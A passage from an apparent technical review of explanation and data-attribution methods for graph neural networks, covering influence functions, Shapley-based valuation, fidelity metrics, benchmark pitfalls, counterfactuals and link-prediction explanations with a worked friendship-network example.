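The formula assumes that each training example appears in one term of the loss. As *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) explains, this assumption fails for graphs, because a person also contributes to the representations of others and so appears in the terms for their labels. Removing Ben takes away his label, his attribute as an input to Ana's and Cara's representations, and his two ties. Removing the ties also changes how much weight each remaining friend gets.

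Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements*, worked out the formula for this case. They used Simple Graph Convolution, a GNN without the non-linear steps between layers, which amounts to averaging over neighbours and then fitting a logistic regression. Suppose that deleting a tie changes person $k$'s representation from $z_k$ to $z'_k$. Chen and colleagues treat this as removing one training example and adding another with the same label, so the weights change by about

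$$\frac1N H^{-1}\sum_{k}\big[\nabla\ell(z_k,y_k)-\nabla\ell(z'_k,y_k)\big]$$

where the sum covers everyone with a label $y_k$. Only people near the deleted tie contribute, since nobody else's representation changes. To remove a whole person, the method deletes all their ties in this way and, if they have a label, adds the ordinary term $\nabla\ell(z_i,y_i)$ for it.

An analyst can also remove a person's label but keep the person in the data. *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models* (2020) draws the same distinction for other dependent data, such as time series, where an analyst can drop an observation but keep its position in the sequence. Removing only the label resembles a user withdrawing a single response, while removing the person resembles a user deleting an account.

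Chen and colleagues tested the estimates by removing nodes and edges from three networks of scientific papers linked by citations, retraining the model each time, and comparing the actual change in loss with the estimate. The rank correlations were between 0.847 and 0.981. The estimates also helped identify nodes that mattered to a different model, a standard graph convolutional network. On the Cora network, removing 15% of the training nodes, chosen by estimated influence, cut that model's accuracy from 81.1% to 57.9%. Removing the nodes with the most ties instead reduced accuracy to 79.0%, and removing nodes at random reduced it to 80.2%.

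These results are strong, but they come from a favourable case. Simple Graph Convolution has a convex loss, so retraining leads to one definite answer. Even in this case, the estimates got worse as Chen and colleagues weakened the regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small.

### Where the estimates fail

The formula assumes that the weights are at a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Developers rarely train them to convergence, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The usual fix is to add a constant to the Hessian so that it has an inverse, but this changes what the formula estimates.

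*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier graph method on a four-layer network. The method predicted how deleting an edge would change how much representations depend on distant nodes and how much neighbours' representations differ. The correlations between the predicted and actual changes were only 0.09 and 0.14.

They also found that the earlier methods left out part of the effect. Deleting an edge shifts the weights, but it also changes the path that messages take when the model makes its prediction. In the ticket example, deleting the tie between Ana and Ben lowers $w$ from 1.385 to 0.9 and raises the share of Ana's friends who follow the band from 1/2 to 1. A method that considers only the weights predicts a fall in her score, when in fact it rises to 0.90. Heo and colleagues add the two parts together:

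$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{shift in weights}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial\epsilon}}_{\text{change in messages}}$$

where $\epsilon$ controls the strength of the edge and $A$ is the matrix of ties. On Cora the two parts were of similar size and barely correlated, so neither can stand in for the other.

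The new method's predictions reached correlations of up to 0.95 with the actual effects, and 0.84 when 100 edges were inserted at once. These correlations aren't directly comparable with the older method's, because the "actual" effect was measured differently. For the older method it came from retraining the model on the edited graph, whereas for their own method Heo and colleagues fine-tuned the existing model with an objective that keeps it close to its original weights and outputs. Their method therefore predicts a small adjustment well, which is easier than predicting the result of training from scratch. The estimates also helped to choose useful edits, which is a more independent test. When Heo and colleagues trained on a version of Cora edited to reduce the estimated loss, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.1%, whereas edits based on the older method gave 80.9%.

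Retraining a neural network may not give a single answer, because its starting weights and the order in which it sees the data are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same data can therefore produce different models, and proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outputs depends on the data. "Ana would have scored 1.0 without Dev's label" would then become a claim about many possible training runs, since one run with the label and one without could differ for reasons unrelated to Dev.

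Redundancy is a problem here too, as it was for the two friends with missed payments. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this by duplicating every example in a dataset. Removing any one example then had no effect, so every leave-one-out value was zero. Ties can also be redundant. *Lethe* (2026) found that when an edge has many alternative routes around it, the rest of the graph largely compensates for its removal. Even an influence function that accurately predicts the effect of one removal would give such an edge almost no credit.

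### Sharing credit among the training data

Data valuation deals with redundancy by applying the Shapley value to training data. The value of a set of examples is the performance of a model trained on that set alone. If we use Ana's score instead of performance, and $w$ is 0 when there are no labels, her score is 1 with Ben's label alone, 0 with Dev's alone and 0.69 with both. The Shapley values are 0.85 for Ben's label and −0.15 for Dev's.

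This calculation covers labels but leaves out people like Cara, who has no label but still affects training. Chi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation*, include them by giving each person a separate entry for every labelled person they affect. In the ticket example, Ben's label has entries for Ben, Ana and Cara, and Dev's has entries for Dev, Cara, Eli and Fay, so Cara has two entries.

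The method, PC-Winter, then averages contributions over orders of arrival, as the Shapley value does, but allows only some orders. A labelled person must arrive before the friends who supply their inputs, because a friend's data can't affect training until there is a label to learn from. Everyone who belongs to one label must also arrive consecutively. These rules leave 24 of the 5,040 possible orders. With Ana's score again as the quantity to divide, Cara's entry under Ben's label gets 0.66 and her entry under Dev's gets −0.27. Cara therefore raised Ana's score through Ben's label and lowered it through Dev's, for a total of 0.39. The value of a tie is likewise the sum of its entries.

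Chi and colleagues tested the values by removing the highest-valued unlabelled nodes from six networks and retraining. Accuracy fell furthest with PC-Winter's ranking, and in most of the networks the drop was considerably larger than with the ordinary Shapley value. On the Cora and Amazon-Photo networks, removing either rule about the order of arrival made the results worse. The researchers also built graphs up from no edges, adding the most valuable first. On Cora, the first 8% of edges matched the full graph's accuracy of 71.3%, and the first 10% reached 72.9%. Some ties therefore make the model worse, and a method that credited ties only for helping the prediction at hand would not reveal that.

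PC-Winter retrains the model for every entry in every order it samples. On Cora, which has only 2,708 nodes, it took 325 orders to converge. To save time, it uses Simple Graph Convolution for the retraining and treats the contribution of neighbours that come late in an order as zero. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it still doesn't scale well.

One way to avoid retraining the model is to value people only for their part in the prediction. *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the trained model fixed and values the neighbours of the nodes the model classifies. The correct labels for those nodes are unknown, so the method can't measure accuracy directly. Instead, it uses other nodes with known labels to learn to estimate Shapley values from signs such as the model's confidence and the similarity between neighbours.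 It keeps only one rule from PC-Winter, that each new neighbour must be connected to those already present. In tests on seven networks, removing the neighbours it ranked highest caused a steeper early fall in accuracy than removing those ranked highest by rival methods, most clearly on Cora and Citeseer. Like other fixed-model methods, it gives Dev's label no credit.

*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still retrains models, but it considers only training nodes within reach of the target and reuses each trained model when the same set of nodes recurs. For a two-layer GNN on Cora, this cut the number of training runs from 28.2 million to 1.7 million and made the calculation about 28 times faster. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) restricts the calculation in a similar way.

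Some evidence supports this shortcut. *GraphToxin* (2025) removed nodes, retrained the model and found that the change in predictions faded quickly with distance. But the model uses the same weights for everyone, so one person's label can affect predictions for people far away. The ticket model uses information from only one step away, so a local calculation would give Ben's label a value of 1 and Dev's a value of 0, instead of 0.85 and −0.15. Across four kinds of model, Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.516 to 0.839 between local and full Shapley values. The agreement was weaker for the GNN than for a nearest-neighbour model, which they attribute partly to randomness in training and partly to distant nodes that still affect the weights.

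## When is an explanation correct?

Different methods give different explanations for the same flag on Ana's loan application, so choosing between them requires a standard. Researchers use three: whether the explanation is true to the model, whether it is true to the process that generated the data (here, whatever makes people miss payments), and whether it convinces the person reading it.

An explanation that cites Ana's low income might convince a loan officer, even if the model ignores income. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) warns against treating a convincing explanation as a correct one. An experiment described in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) shows why. Researchers trained an image classifier on random labels, so it could do no better than guess. Most of the explanation methods still produced sensible-looking maps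 of a handwritten digit.

Nobody has a list of correct explanations for a trained model, so researchers either change the input and see how the output changes, or build a known answer into artificial data and check whether the explainer finds it.

### Keeping and removing

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches what the model does. Let $G$ be the full input, $S$ the explanation and $p$ the probability that the model gives to its original prediction. There are two versions:

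$$\mathrm{Fid}^-(S)=p(G)-p(S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+(S)=p(G)-p(G\setminus S)$$

Fid⁻ keeps only the explanation, and a value near 0 means that the explanation is sufficient. Fid⁺ removes the explanation, and a high value means that it is necessary. The lender's two possible rules give these scores for Ana:

| Explanation | "At least one friend" | "Both friends" |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Fid⁻ = 0, Fid⁺ = 0 | Fid⁻ = 1, Fid⁺ = 1 |
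| Cara | Fid⁻ = 0, Fid⁺ = 0 | Fid⁻ = 1, Fid⁺ = 1 |
| Ben and Cara | Fid⁻ = 0, Fid⁺ = 1 | Fid⁻ = 0, Fid⁺ = 1 |

If one friend is enough for a flag, Ben and Cara each pass the first test perfectly and fail the second completely, so neither measure distinguishes between them. Together they pass both tests, but so would the entire network. Funke and colleagues make this objection to Fid⁺, which the complete input always maximises. A fidelity score therefore means little without the size of the explanation.

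Tan and colleagues, whose method CF² looks for explanations that pass both tests, count how often each test succeeds across $n$ predictions:

$$PS=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\Phi(S_i)=\Phi(G_i)\big],\qquad PN=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\Phi(G_i\setminus S_i)\neq\Phi(G_i)\big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the predicted class, and $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. $PS$ is the probability of sufficiency and $PN$ is the probability of necessity. Suppose the lender flags 100 people under the "at least one" rule. Of these people, 60 have one friend with a missed payment and 40 have two. An explainer that names one such friend for each person gets $PS=1$ and $PN=0.6$. The low $PN$ makes the explainer look wrong in 40 cases, although every friend it named was enough for a flag.

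Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object to tests by removal on these grounds in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

### Several right answers

Cases like Ana's are common. Funke and colleagues ran a variant of their method Zorro that, after finding one sufficient explanation, searches the remaining data for another. For about half of the 300 nodes they studied, it found between 2 and 10 disjoint explanations, meaning that no two used the same attribute of the same node. Two of them could still include different attributes of the same person. This result held for every type of GNN they tried. Each explanation preserved the prediction at least 85% of the time when random values replaced everything else. They expect that there are many more explanations that partly overlap.

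Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in a standard test of explainers in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*. The test network, BA-Shapes, is a random graph of 300 nodes with 80 five-node "houses" attached, each a square with a triangle on top. The model has to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as outside any house. The official explanation for a node in a house is the whole house.

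Himmelhuber and colleagues trained a GNN on this network and fed it parts of the house. For left-shoulder nodes, the whole house nearly always gave the correct prediction, but so did the triangle alone and the square alone, with about the same uncertainty. An explainer that returns only the triangle would still score lower on the test for omitting the rest of the house, even though the triangle works as well.

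### Planted answers

Tests of this kind are still the norm. Tortorella (2025) describes the typical evaluation as starting with benchmark datasets annotated with true explanations. These annotations describe how the researchers generated the data. They correctly explain the model's predictions only if the model learned to use the pattern the researchers planted, and Faber and colleagues list several ways it might not have.

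A model may recognise a class by the absence of something. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a GNN built from decision trees, which make its rules readable. Trained to tell graphs with a house from graphs with a cycle, the GNN learned to recognise only the house and classified every graph without one as a cycle. No part of the cycle was responsible for that prediction, so an explainer that highlighted the planted cycle would have been wrong about the model.

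A model may also need only part of the pattern. The same kind of model found nodes on a cycle attached to a tree by detecting nodes whose neighbours have exactly two ties. This was enough to separate the cycle from the rest of the graph, so the model didn't have to detect whether the cycle closed.

Some planted patterns are so easy to find that an explainer can score well without examining the model. Personalised PageRank, for example, ranks nodes by how often someone would visit them while walking at random along the ties and repeatedly jumping back to the target. The ranking is the same whatever the model has learned. Chaszczewicz reports that Amara and colleagues found that simple baselines like this one almost always beat the more sophisticated explainers on the early artificial datasets.

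Finally, the model may be too weak to have learned the pattern, or its architecture may lead it to use other parts of the graph. An explainer's score can then be misleading. Funke and colleagues trained a GNN on an artificial network with houses and tested explainers at several stages of training. At the start, when the weights were random and the model classified none of the house nodes correctly, 94% of the nodes selected by a gradient method belonged to the house, compared with 87% after full training. The score was higher before training, probably because a node's closest neighbours tend to be in the same house.

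### Better benchmarks and conflicting winners

Faber and colleagues respond by designing three benchmarks with better artificial data. Chaszczewicz reports that no method succeeded on all three. Gradient methods had mixed results, and two explainers designed for graphs, including GNNExplainer, did poorly.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces ShapeGGen, which generates networks meant to be learnable by the model and to avoid redundant or trivial explanations. This makes the model more likely to use the planted pattern but doesn't guarantee it, since that depends on what the model learns in training. *BAGEL* (2022) raises the same doubt about planted explanations when it argues for a broader benchmark. It adds size and stability to the criteria, since people find short explanations easier to follow, and a small change in the input should not produce a very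 different explanation.

Another option is to plant a fault in the model. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) does this with the MixMotif dataset, in which each graph combines a pattern with a background. Any background can accompany any pattern in the clean version, but in the biased version certain backgrounds tend to occur with certain patterns, so a model can learn to rely on the background. The researchers tune each explainer on a model trained on clean data, then apply it to the biased model. A good explainer should expose the bias, even though the background is the wrong answer to the original task. The test therefore checks whether an explanation is true to the model separately from whether it is true to the data, which most planted benchmarks don't do. *A True-to-the-Model Benchmark for Edge-Level Attributions of GNN Explainers*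 (Nerini, 2025) also makes being true to the model the explicit standard, for scores given to individual edges.

Amara and colleagues' benchmark, GraphFramEx, doesn't use planted answers on its ten real datasets. It measures how the model's prediction changes when the explanation is removed or when only the explanation is kept. On these more complex graphs, the simple gradient method did best overall. Amara and colleagues turned their results into a decision tree for choosing an explainer based on the type of explanation and the measure that matters to the user. When they tried the tree on a new dataset, the best explainer was one that it never recommended.

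Results conflict in other comparisons too. Chaszczewicz notes that SubgraphX, which searches for connected groups, did best on data from ShapeGGen, but gradient methods did best on three real datasets in the same study. In a separate survey, SubgraphX was clearly superior on real data, while gradient methods did better in a study of malware. In another comparison, the best explainer depended on both the dataset and the type of GNN. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence about which explainer suits a friend recommender or a lender, and it makes more sense to test several on the model in question.

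### Inputs the model has never seen

Tests that keep or remove parts of a network have another weakness: the fragment that remains may be unlike anything in the model's training data. Suppose an explainer selects only the tie between Ana and Cara in the six-person network. Each of them then has one friend, so in a graph convolutional network the weight of Cara's message to Ana rises from 0.29 to $1/\sqrt{2\times2}$, or 0.50. The test is meant to isolate Cara's message, but it also amplifies it. The training data may also have included no two people who were friends only with each other.

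If a model's prediction changes when only the edges in the explanation are kept, the explanation may have left out something important, or the model may be responding badly to unfamiliar input. Himmelhuber and colleagues' results are ambiguous in this way. On BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph containing house-shaped groups of nodes, keeping only the edges selected by GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 19% of nodes. For nodes at the top of a house, keeping six edges changed it for 66%.

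Robust fidelity measures reduce the problem by deleting less at a time. Let $R_\alpha(S)$ be a random selection that includes each edge of $S$ with probability $\alpha$. The robust versions average over many selections:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^+_\alpha(S)=\mathbb E\big[p(G)-p(G\setminus R_\alpha(S))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{Fid}^-_\beta(S)=\mathbb E\big[p(G)-p(G\setminus R_\beta(G\setminus S))\big]$$

The first deletes part of the explanation, and the second deletes part of the rest of the graph. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 1, these are the ordinary measures. With smaller values, the altered graphs stay closer to the original.

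The choice of $\alpha$ affects scores as well as realism. If the explanation is Ana's two friends and $\alpha=0.5$, the flag disappears with probability 0.75 under the "both friends" rule, where deleting either tie is enough, and with probability 0.25 under the "at least one" rule, where both ties must be deleted. Partial deletion can therefore distinguish two rules that ordinary fidelity scores alike. However, it also penalises redundancy. If Ana had ten friends with missed payments and one were enough for a flag, an explanation containing all ten would score only 0.001.

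Zorro's measure keeps the graph's structure realistic by leaving every tie in place, but the random data it fills in can still be unrealistic.

Researchers can also train a new model on the selected data, so that it isn't tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Funke and colleagues did this with the Cora citation network, in which each paper has 1,433 attributes. A GNN trained on the ten attributes that Zorro selected most often reached 72% accuracy, compared with 79% when trained on all 1,433. This shows that the ten attributes contain much of the information needed for the task. It is weaker evidence about the original model, because the new one might use those attributes differently.

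### Direction, random seeds and models that explain themselves

Many GNNs treat ties as mutual even when they aren't. If Ana follows Ben but he doesn't follow her, the data often record only that they have a tie. Sun, Li and Dong (2025) studied the consequences in *Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations*. They built artificial networks in which the direction of some edges mattered, and processed each network twice, once making every edge mutual and once preserving direction. On one network, GNNExplainer picked out the planted edges with an AUC of 0.793 when edges were mutual and 0.914 when direction was preserved. On BA-Shapes, where direction is irrelevant, the AUCs were 0.925 and 0.926.

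Sun and colleagues conclude that ignoring direction makes explanations less faithful. But they trained a separate model on each version of the data, so they compared explanations of two different models. A model trained without directions can't use them, and an explanation without directions may still be faithful to that model. The experiment does show that such an explanation is a worse guide to the process behind the data, which is reason enough for an investigator tracing money through a chain of accounts to keep the directions.

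Explanations can also vary when the data stay the same. Cvetkovic (2026) found that GNNExplainer's output in graph classification depends heavily on the model, the explainer's settings and the random seed, which sets its starting point. Redundancy is one reason to expect this, since the starting point can determine which of two equally good explanations the search finds. Several of the differing explanations may therefore be correct, while others may be wrong. Testing each one for sufficiency helps to tell which.

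The explanations of self-explaining GNNs, such as Zhu, Luo and Tang's link predictor, need testing too. Suppose one part of a model takes everyone's data as input and selects a friend of Ana's, and a second part predicts from that friend's record alone. If the first part selects Ben whenever it calculates that Ana is a bad risk, and Cara otherwise, the second part can learn to flag Ana whenever it receives Ben's record. Ben's record would be the second part's only input, but the decision would depend on data that the explanation doesn't mention.

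One way to detect this is to change the data of people the model did not select and run both parts again. If the prediction changes, the stated explanation was not sufficient.

Even a fully readable model can come with a misleading explanation. The rule "anything that isn't a house is a cycle" is easy to understand, but *DT+GNN* shows that converting it into importance scores for nodes, which highlight a subgraph, gives the wrong explanation for cycles. A sentence stating the rule would be a correct explanation.

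### Is the smallest change unique?

Counterfactual explanations seem to offer a clearer standard, because we can check whether an edit changes the prediction by running the model on the edited input, without a planted answer. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026) take this position in *ATEX-CF* and argue that the pitfalls Faber and colleagues describe don't apply to their own method.

ATEX-CF looks for a few edits that change the prediction, either deleting ties near the target or adding ties suggested by GOttack, a method designed to fool GNNs. Each candidate tie has a number between −1 and 1, which is rounded to "delete", "leave alone" or "add". The method adjusts these numbers to change the prediction, with penalties for the number of edits and for unrealistic jumps in how many friends people have or how closely their friends know one another. Finally, it tries dropping each edit in turn and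 leaves it out if the prediction still changes.

In Zhang and colleagues' loan example, an applicant with three ties needs more than three, so only adding a tie can change the outcome. On the Cora network, ATEX-CF changed 72% of predictions with an average of 1.63 edits, compared with 49% and 1.70 for CF-GNNExplainer, which only deletes ties. ATEX-CF also had the highest plausibility score, 0.75 against 0.64, but that comparison is less informative because the score uses the same penalties that ATEX-CF is designed to minimise.

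Zhang and colleagues define a minimal counterfactual as a set of edits that changes the prediction when no smaller part of the set would. They also claim that only one such set exists. They infer this from the assumption that the effect of edits is submodular, meaning that an edit never has a larger effect after other edits than it would have without them.

This does not follow, as a simple case of their own additive model shows. The model gives a person a score,

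$$s=b+\sum_{u} w_u r_u$$

where $b$ is a constant, $r_u$ is the contribution of friend $u$ and $w_u$ is its weight. The prediction holds as long as $s$ is above 0. Suppose Cara's three friends, Ana, Ben and Dev, have all missed payments. Each contributes 1, and $b=-1.5$, so the model flags Cara if at least two of her friends have missed payments. Her score is 1.5. Deleting one tie lowers it to 0.5, and she keeps the flag. Deleting any two lowers it to −0.5, which clears her.

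Any two of the three friends form a minimal counterfactual, so there are three: Ana and Ben, Ana and Dev, and Ben and Dev. Every deletion lowers the score by 1, which satisfies the submodularity assumption. The same three counterfactuals would remain if the effects strictly diminished. If the first deletion lowered the score by 1.2 and the second by 0.8, one deletion would leave 0.3 and any two would again leave −0.5. Submodularity limits how the effects of edits combine, but it doesn't single out one counterfactual when the model treats the friends identically.

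Zhang and colleagues allow for several minimal sets and propose choosing one by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in alphabetical or numerical order. This makes the output reproducible, but in Cara's case it would always name Ana and Ben and never Dev, for a reason unrelated to the model. Faber and colleagues' concern about redundant evidence therefore applies to counterfactuals too, even though they involve no planted answer.

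### What an evaluation should report

Since several explanations can be correct, an evaluation should report how many of them the explainer finds and how much its answers change with the random seed. It should also say which standard of correctness it is testing. If it tests whether explanations are true to the model, it should report both Fid⁻ and Fid⁺ for explanations of the same size and describe how it removes people or ties. It should also give the formulas, because papers name these measures inconsistently. Sun and colleagues use Fid⁻ for the drop after removing the explanation and treat a low value as good, whereas Funke and colleagues call that drop Fid⁺. In *ATEX-CF*, "fidelity" is the fall in the model's confidence after the counterfactual edits.

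Many explainers produce weights, and an explainer's score can depend on how those weights are turned into a list. In one of Funke and colleagues' tests on Cora, a gradient method's raw weights scored 0.15 on their fidelity measure, the same as an empty explanation. When they kept the highest-weighted half of the nodes and attributes at full strength, the method scored 0.89. For planted answers, Himmelhuber and colleagues recommend against relying on the usual AUC, since nearly all edges lie outside the planted pattern and are easy to rank low. For shoulder nodes, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.98 but scored only 0.51 on a measure based on precision and recall, which ignores the edges that the explainer correctly leaves out. Himmelhuber and colleagues also warn against setting the explanation's size to that of the planted pattern, because a user with real data would not know it.

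An explainer's scores should be compared with those of baselines that take little compute, such as an empty explanation, a random one and personalised PageRank. If the explainer doesn't beat them, its scores are little evidence that its explanations are correct. Another check is to run the explainer on an untrained copy of the model. If an explanation looks just as good there, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

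Results should also include the cases where a method finds no explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that CF-GNNExplainer had no explanation for 226 of 280 correctly classified papers in the Cora network. As is common, they average the size and plausibility of counterfactuals over successful cases only. A method that succeeds only in easy cases can therefore appear to give short and realistic explanations, unless its success rate is reported with the average.

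## Why does a model predict a link between two people?

When a platform suggests Dev to Ana, Dev's friends can matter as much to the prediction as Ana's, and so can the way the model compares the two people.

### Encoder and decoder

Most GNNs that predict links have two parts. The encoder computes a representation of each person by message passing. The decoder takes two representations and returns a score:

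$$p_{ij}=\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(i),\mathrm{Enc}(j)\big)$$

A common decoder is the inner product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A sigmoid function then turns the sum into a probability. Cosine similarity treats the lists as vectors and divides their inner product by the product of their lengths, so only their directions matter.

Suppose each person has one number for running and one for chess. Cara, Dev, Eli and Fay are runners (1, 0), Ben is a chess player (0, 1), and Ana does both (0.5, 0.5). The encoder adds the average of their friends' numbers to each person's own. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Borile, Perotti and Panisson, 2023) uses this rule in a similar example. Ana's representation is then (1, 1) and Dev's is (2, 0), so their inner product is 2 and their cosine similarity is 0.71.

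| Change | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.71 |
| Delete the tie Ana–Ben | 3 | 0.95 |
| Delete the tie Ana–Cara | 1 | 0.32 |
| Delete the tie Cara–Dev | 2 | 0.71 |
| Delete every tie | 0.5 | 0.71 |

Ana's tie to Cara moves Ana's representation closer to Dev's, while her tie to Ben moves it farther away. GNNExplainer can't show this difference because its weights run only from 0 to 1. Borile and colleagues found that methods that allow negative scores, such as integrated gradients, can show it. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient for each input as the inputs move from a blank starting point to their actual values.

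Deleting the tie between Cara and Dev doesn't change the prediction, because Dev's other friends are runners too. The model favours Dev because Ana has a friend who runs, and it would favour him even if that friend didn't know him.

Missing ties can also count as evidence. If Ana befriended Gus, a second chess player, the inner product would fall from 2 to 1.67, so the suggestion depends partly on her not knowing him. Missing ties also affect training, because the model uses unconnected pairs as examples of what to score low. But almost all possible ties in a large network are missing, so an explanation can mention only a few of them.

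### The decoder's effect on explanations

Deleting every tie leaves the cosine at 0.71. An explainer that searches for the smallest set of ties that preserves the score could therefore return an empty set, even though deleting one tie can more than halve the score. With the inner product, the empty set would not preserve the score, because deleting every tie lowers it to 0.5.

Borile and colleagues found this problem in trained models. When the decoder used cosine similarity, GNNExplainer rated no edges or attributes as important. They also applied integrated gradients to two models that differed only in the decoder, and the explanations were much worse for the one that used cosine similarity. The other explainers gave similar results. Choosing a decoder for its accuracy may therefore also determine whether standard explainers work.

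The main tests used the inner product. The first ones were on two kinds of artificial network, one in which nodes link to others in the same group and one in which links complete triangles. GNNExplainer missed many of the relevant edges in the first kind, because it favours small explanations and a group contains many edges. On the second kind, it did about as well as the other explainers. Like other tests with answers built into the data, these assume that the model learned the intended rule.

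For real data, they used two citation networks, Cora and PubMed, and a network of interactions between 1,514 drugs. There was no planted answer, so they removed all the edges and put them back in order of importance according to the explainer. If the explainer is right, the model's score for the pair should recover faster than it does when edges return in random order. They summarised the result as

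$$s=\frac{A_+}{U}-\frac{A_-}{L}$$

Here $A_+$ is the area between the curves where the explainer's curve is above the random one, and $U$ is the whole area above the random curve. $A_-$ and $L$ are the corresponding areas below the random curve. A perfect explainer would score close to 1 and a random one about 0. The median scores for edges were as follows.

| Explainer | Cora | PubMed | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
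| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Deconvolution | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.10 |

Deconvolution and layer-wise relevance propagation both trace the output backwards through the network's layers, but they use different rules. Integrated gradients did best throughout, whether the test inserted or removed edges.

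All these scores are for one encoder, a graph isomorphism network. The other encoder, a variational graph autoencoder, predicted links in Cora slightly better, with an AUC of 0.952 against 0.904. Yet inserting or deleting edges in order of importance scored barely better than doing so in random order, whichever explainer ranked them. Borile and colleagues infer that this model took most of its information from the attributes, which for Cora are the words in each paper. A list of citations would therefore explain little about why it predicted a link. None of the tests used friendships, and profiles may be less informative than the words of a paper, so a model trained on a social platform could rely more on edges.

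### How the score changes when a tie weakens

Some link predictors use a network embedding rather than an encoder. The embedding gives each person a position in space, and training adjusts the positions until they fit the observed ties. Two people who end up close together get a high score. Deleting a tie doesn't change the score until the positions are readjusted, so an explainer has to compute how they would move.

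Kang, Lijffijt and De Bie (2019) do this in *ExplaiNE*. Let $A$ be the matrix of ties and $X$ the positions. The embedding method chooses the positions $X^*$ that maximise an objective $\mathcal L(A,X)$, so the gradient there is zero:

$$F(A,X^*)=\nabla_X\mathcal L(A,X^*)=0$$

If the tie between $k$ and $l$ weakens slightly, the positions have to shift to keep this gradient at zero. The implicit function theorem gives the shift:

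$$\frac{\partial X^*}{\partial a_{kl}}=-H^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $\mathcal L$ with respect to the positions. The score $g_{ij}$ for Ana and Dev depends on the ties through the positions, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial a_{kl}}=-\nabla_X g_{ij}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_{kl}}$$

This applies the reasoning behind influence functions to ties. If the derivative of the score with respect to an existing tie is large and positive, weakening the tie would lower the score, so the tie is a reason for the prediction. If the derivative for a missing tie is large and negative, adding the tie would lower the score, so its absence is a reason.

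Kang and colleagues reject the seemingly more direct method of deleting the tie and computing a new embedding, because it takes too long to repeat for every tie and because the new embedding might settle in a different local optimum. The score could then change for reasons that have little to do with the tie.

The exact derivative is also expensive. With $n$ people and $d$ coordinates each, the computation grows with $(nd)^3$. Kang and colleagues therefore consider only Ana's own ties and let only her position move, so the matrix to invert has $d$ rows instead of $nd$. For the embedding in their tests, the result is

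$$\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial a_{ik}}\approx\gamma^2P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})\,(x_i-x_j)^{\top}(-H_i)^{-1}(x_i-x_k)$$

where $x_i$ is Ana's position, $x_j$ is Dev's, $x_k$ is that of the friend in question, $P_{ij}$ is the predicted probability and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Suppose they all lie on a line, with Ben at −1, Ana at 0, Cara at 1 and Dev at 2. The two differences multiply to $(-2)(-1)=2$ for Cara and $(-2)(1)=-2$ for Ben, and everything else in the formula is positive. Ana's tie to Cara therefore supports the suggestion and her tie to Ben counts against it. A friend further in Dev's direction would support it more.

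Kang and colleagues compared the approximation with the exact derivative on a network of 796 characters from the *Game of Thrones* books. Both methods identified the same tie as the main reason for each character's top predicted link, and they agreed on the top five ties in 789 cases. Such agreement is easier to reach when there are few ties to choose from, and 668 of the characters have ten or fewer. The researchers also compared full rankings for existing ties using the Kendall tau distance, the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. The average distance was 0.008, against 0.49 for a random ranking. Those figures come from the supplement, and the main text gives 0.05 and 0.51 for what appears to be the same check. By either pair of figures, the approximation is very close to the exact derivative. The check does not measure how well the derivative predicts what would happen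 if a tie were removed entirely.

The approximation took about a thousandth of a second per pair on an eight-dimensional embedding of this network, compared with 25 minutes for the exact version.

Ignoring other people's ties has weaker support. Kang and colleagues found that the derivatives for a person's own ties were far larger than those for randomly chosen pairs elsewhere in the network. But random pairs seldom include the other person in the predicted link, here Dev. His position affects the score just as Ana's does, and his ties affect his position directly. An explanation for Ana can include her tie to Cara but not Cara's tie to Dev, which may matter just as much.

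They also tested whether the explanations made sense. In a network of 23,359 researchers, they took pairs who had written only one paper together, assuming that another author of that paper had often introduced them. For the researchers they examined, ExplaiNE tended to rank the shared paper's other authors highly as reasons for the tie. In a network of film ratings, the films it gave as reasons for a recommendation shared more genres with the recommended film than random choices from the user's history did. Both tests suggest that the explanations are plausible accounts of collaboration and taste, but they are only indirect evidence that the explanations reflect how the model makes its predictions.

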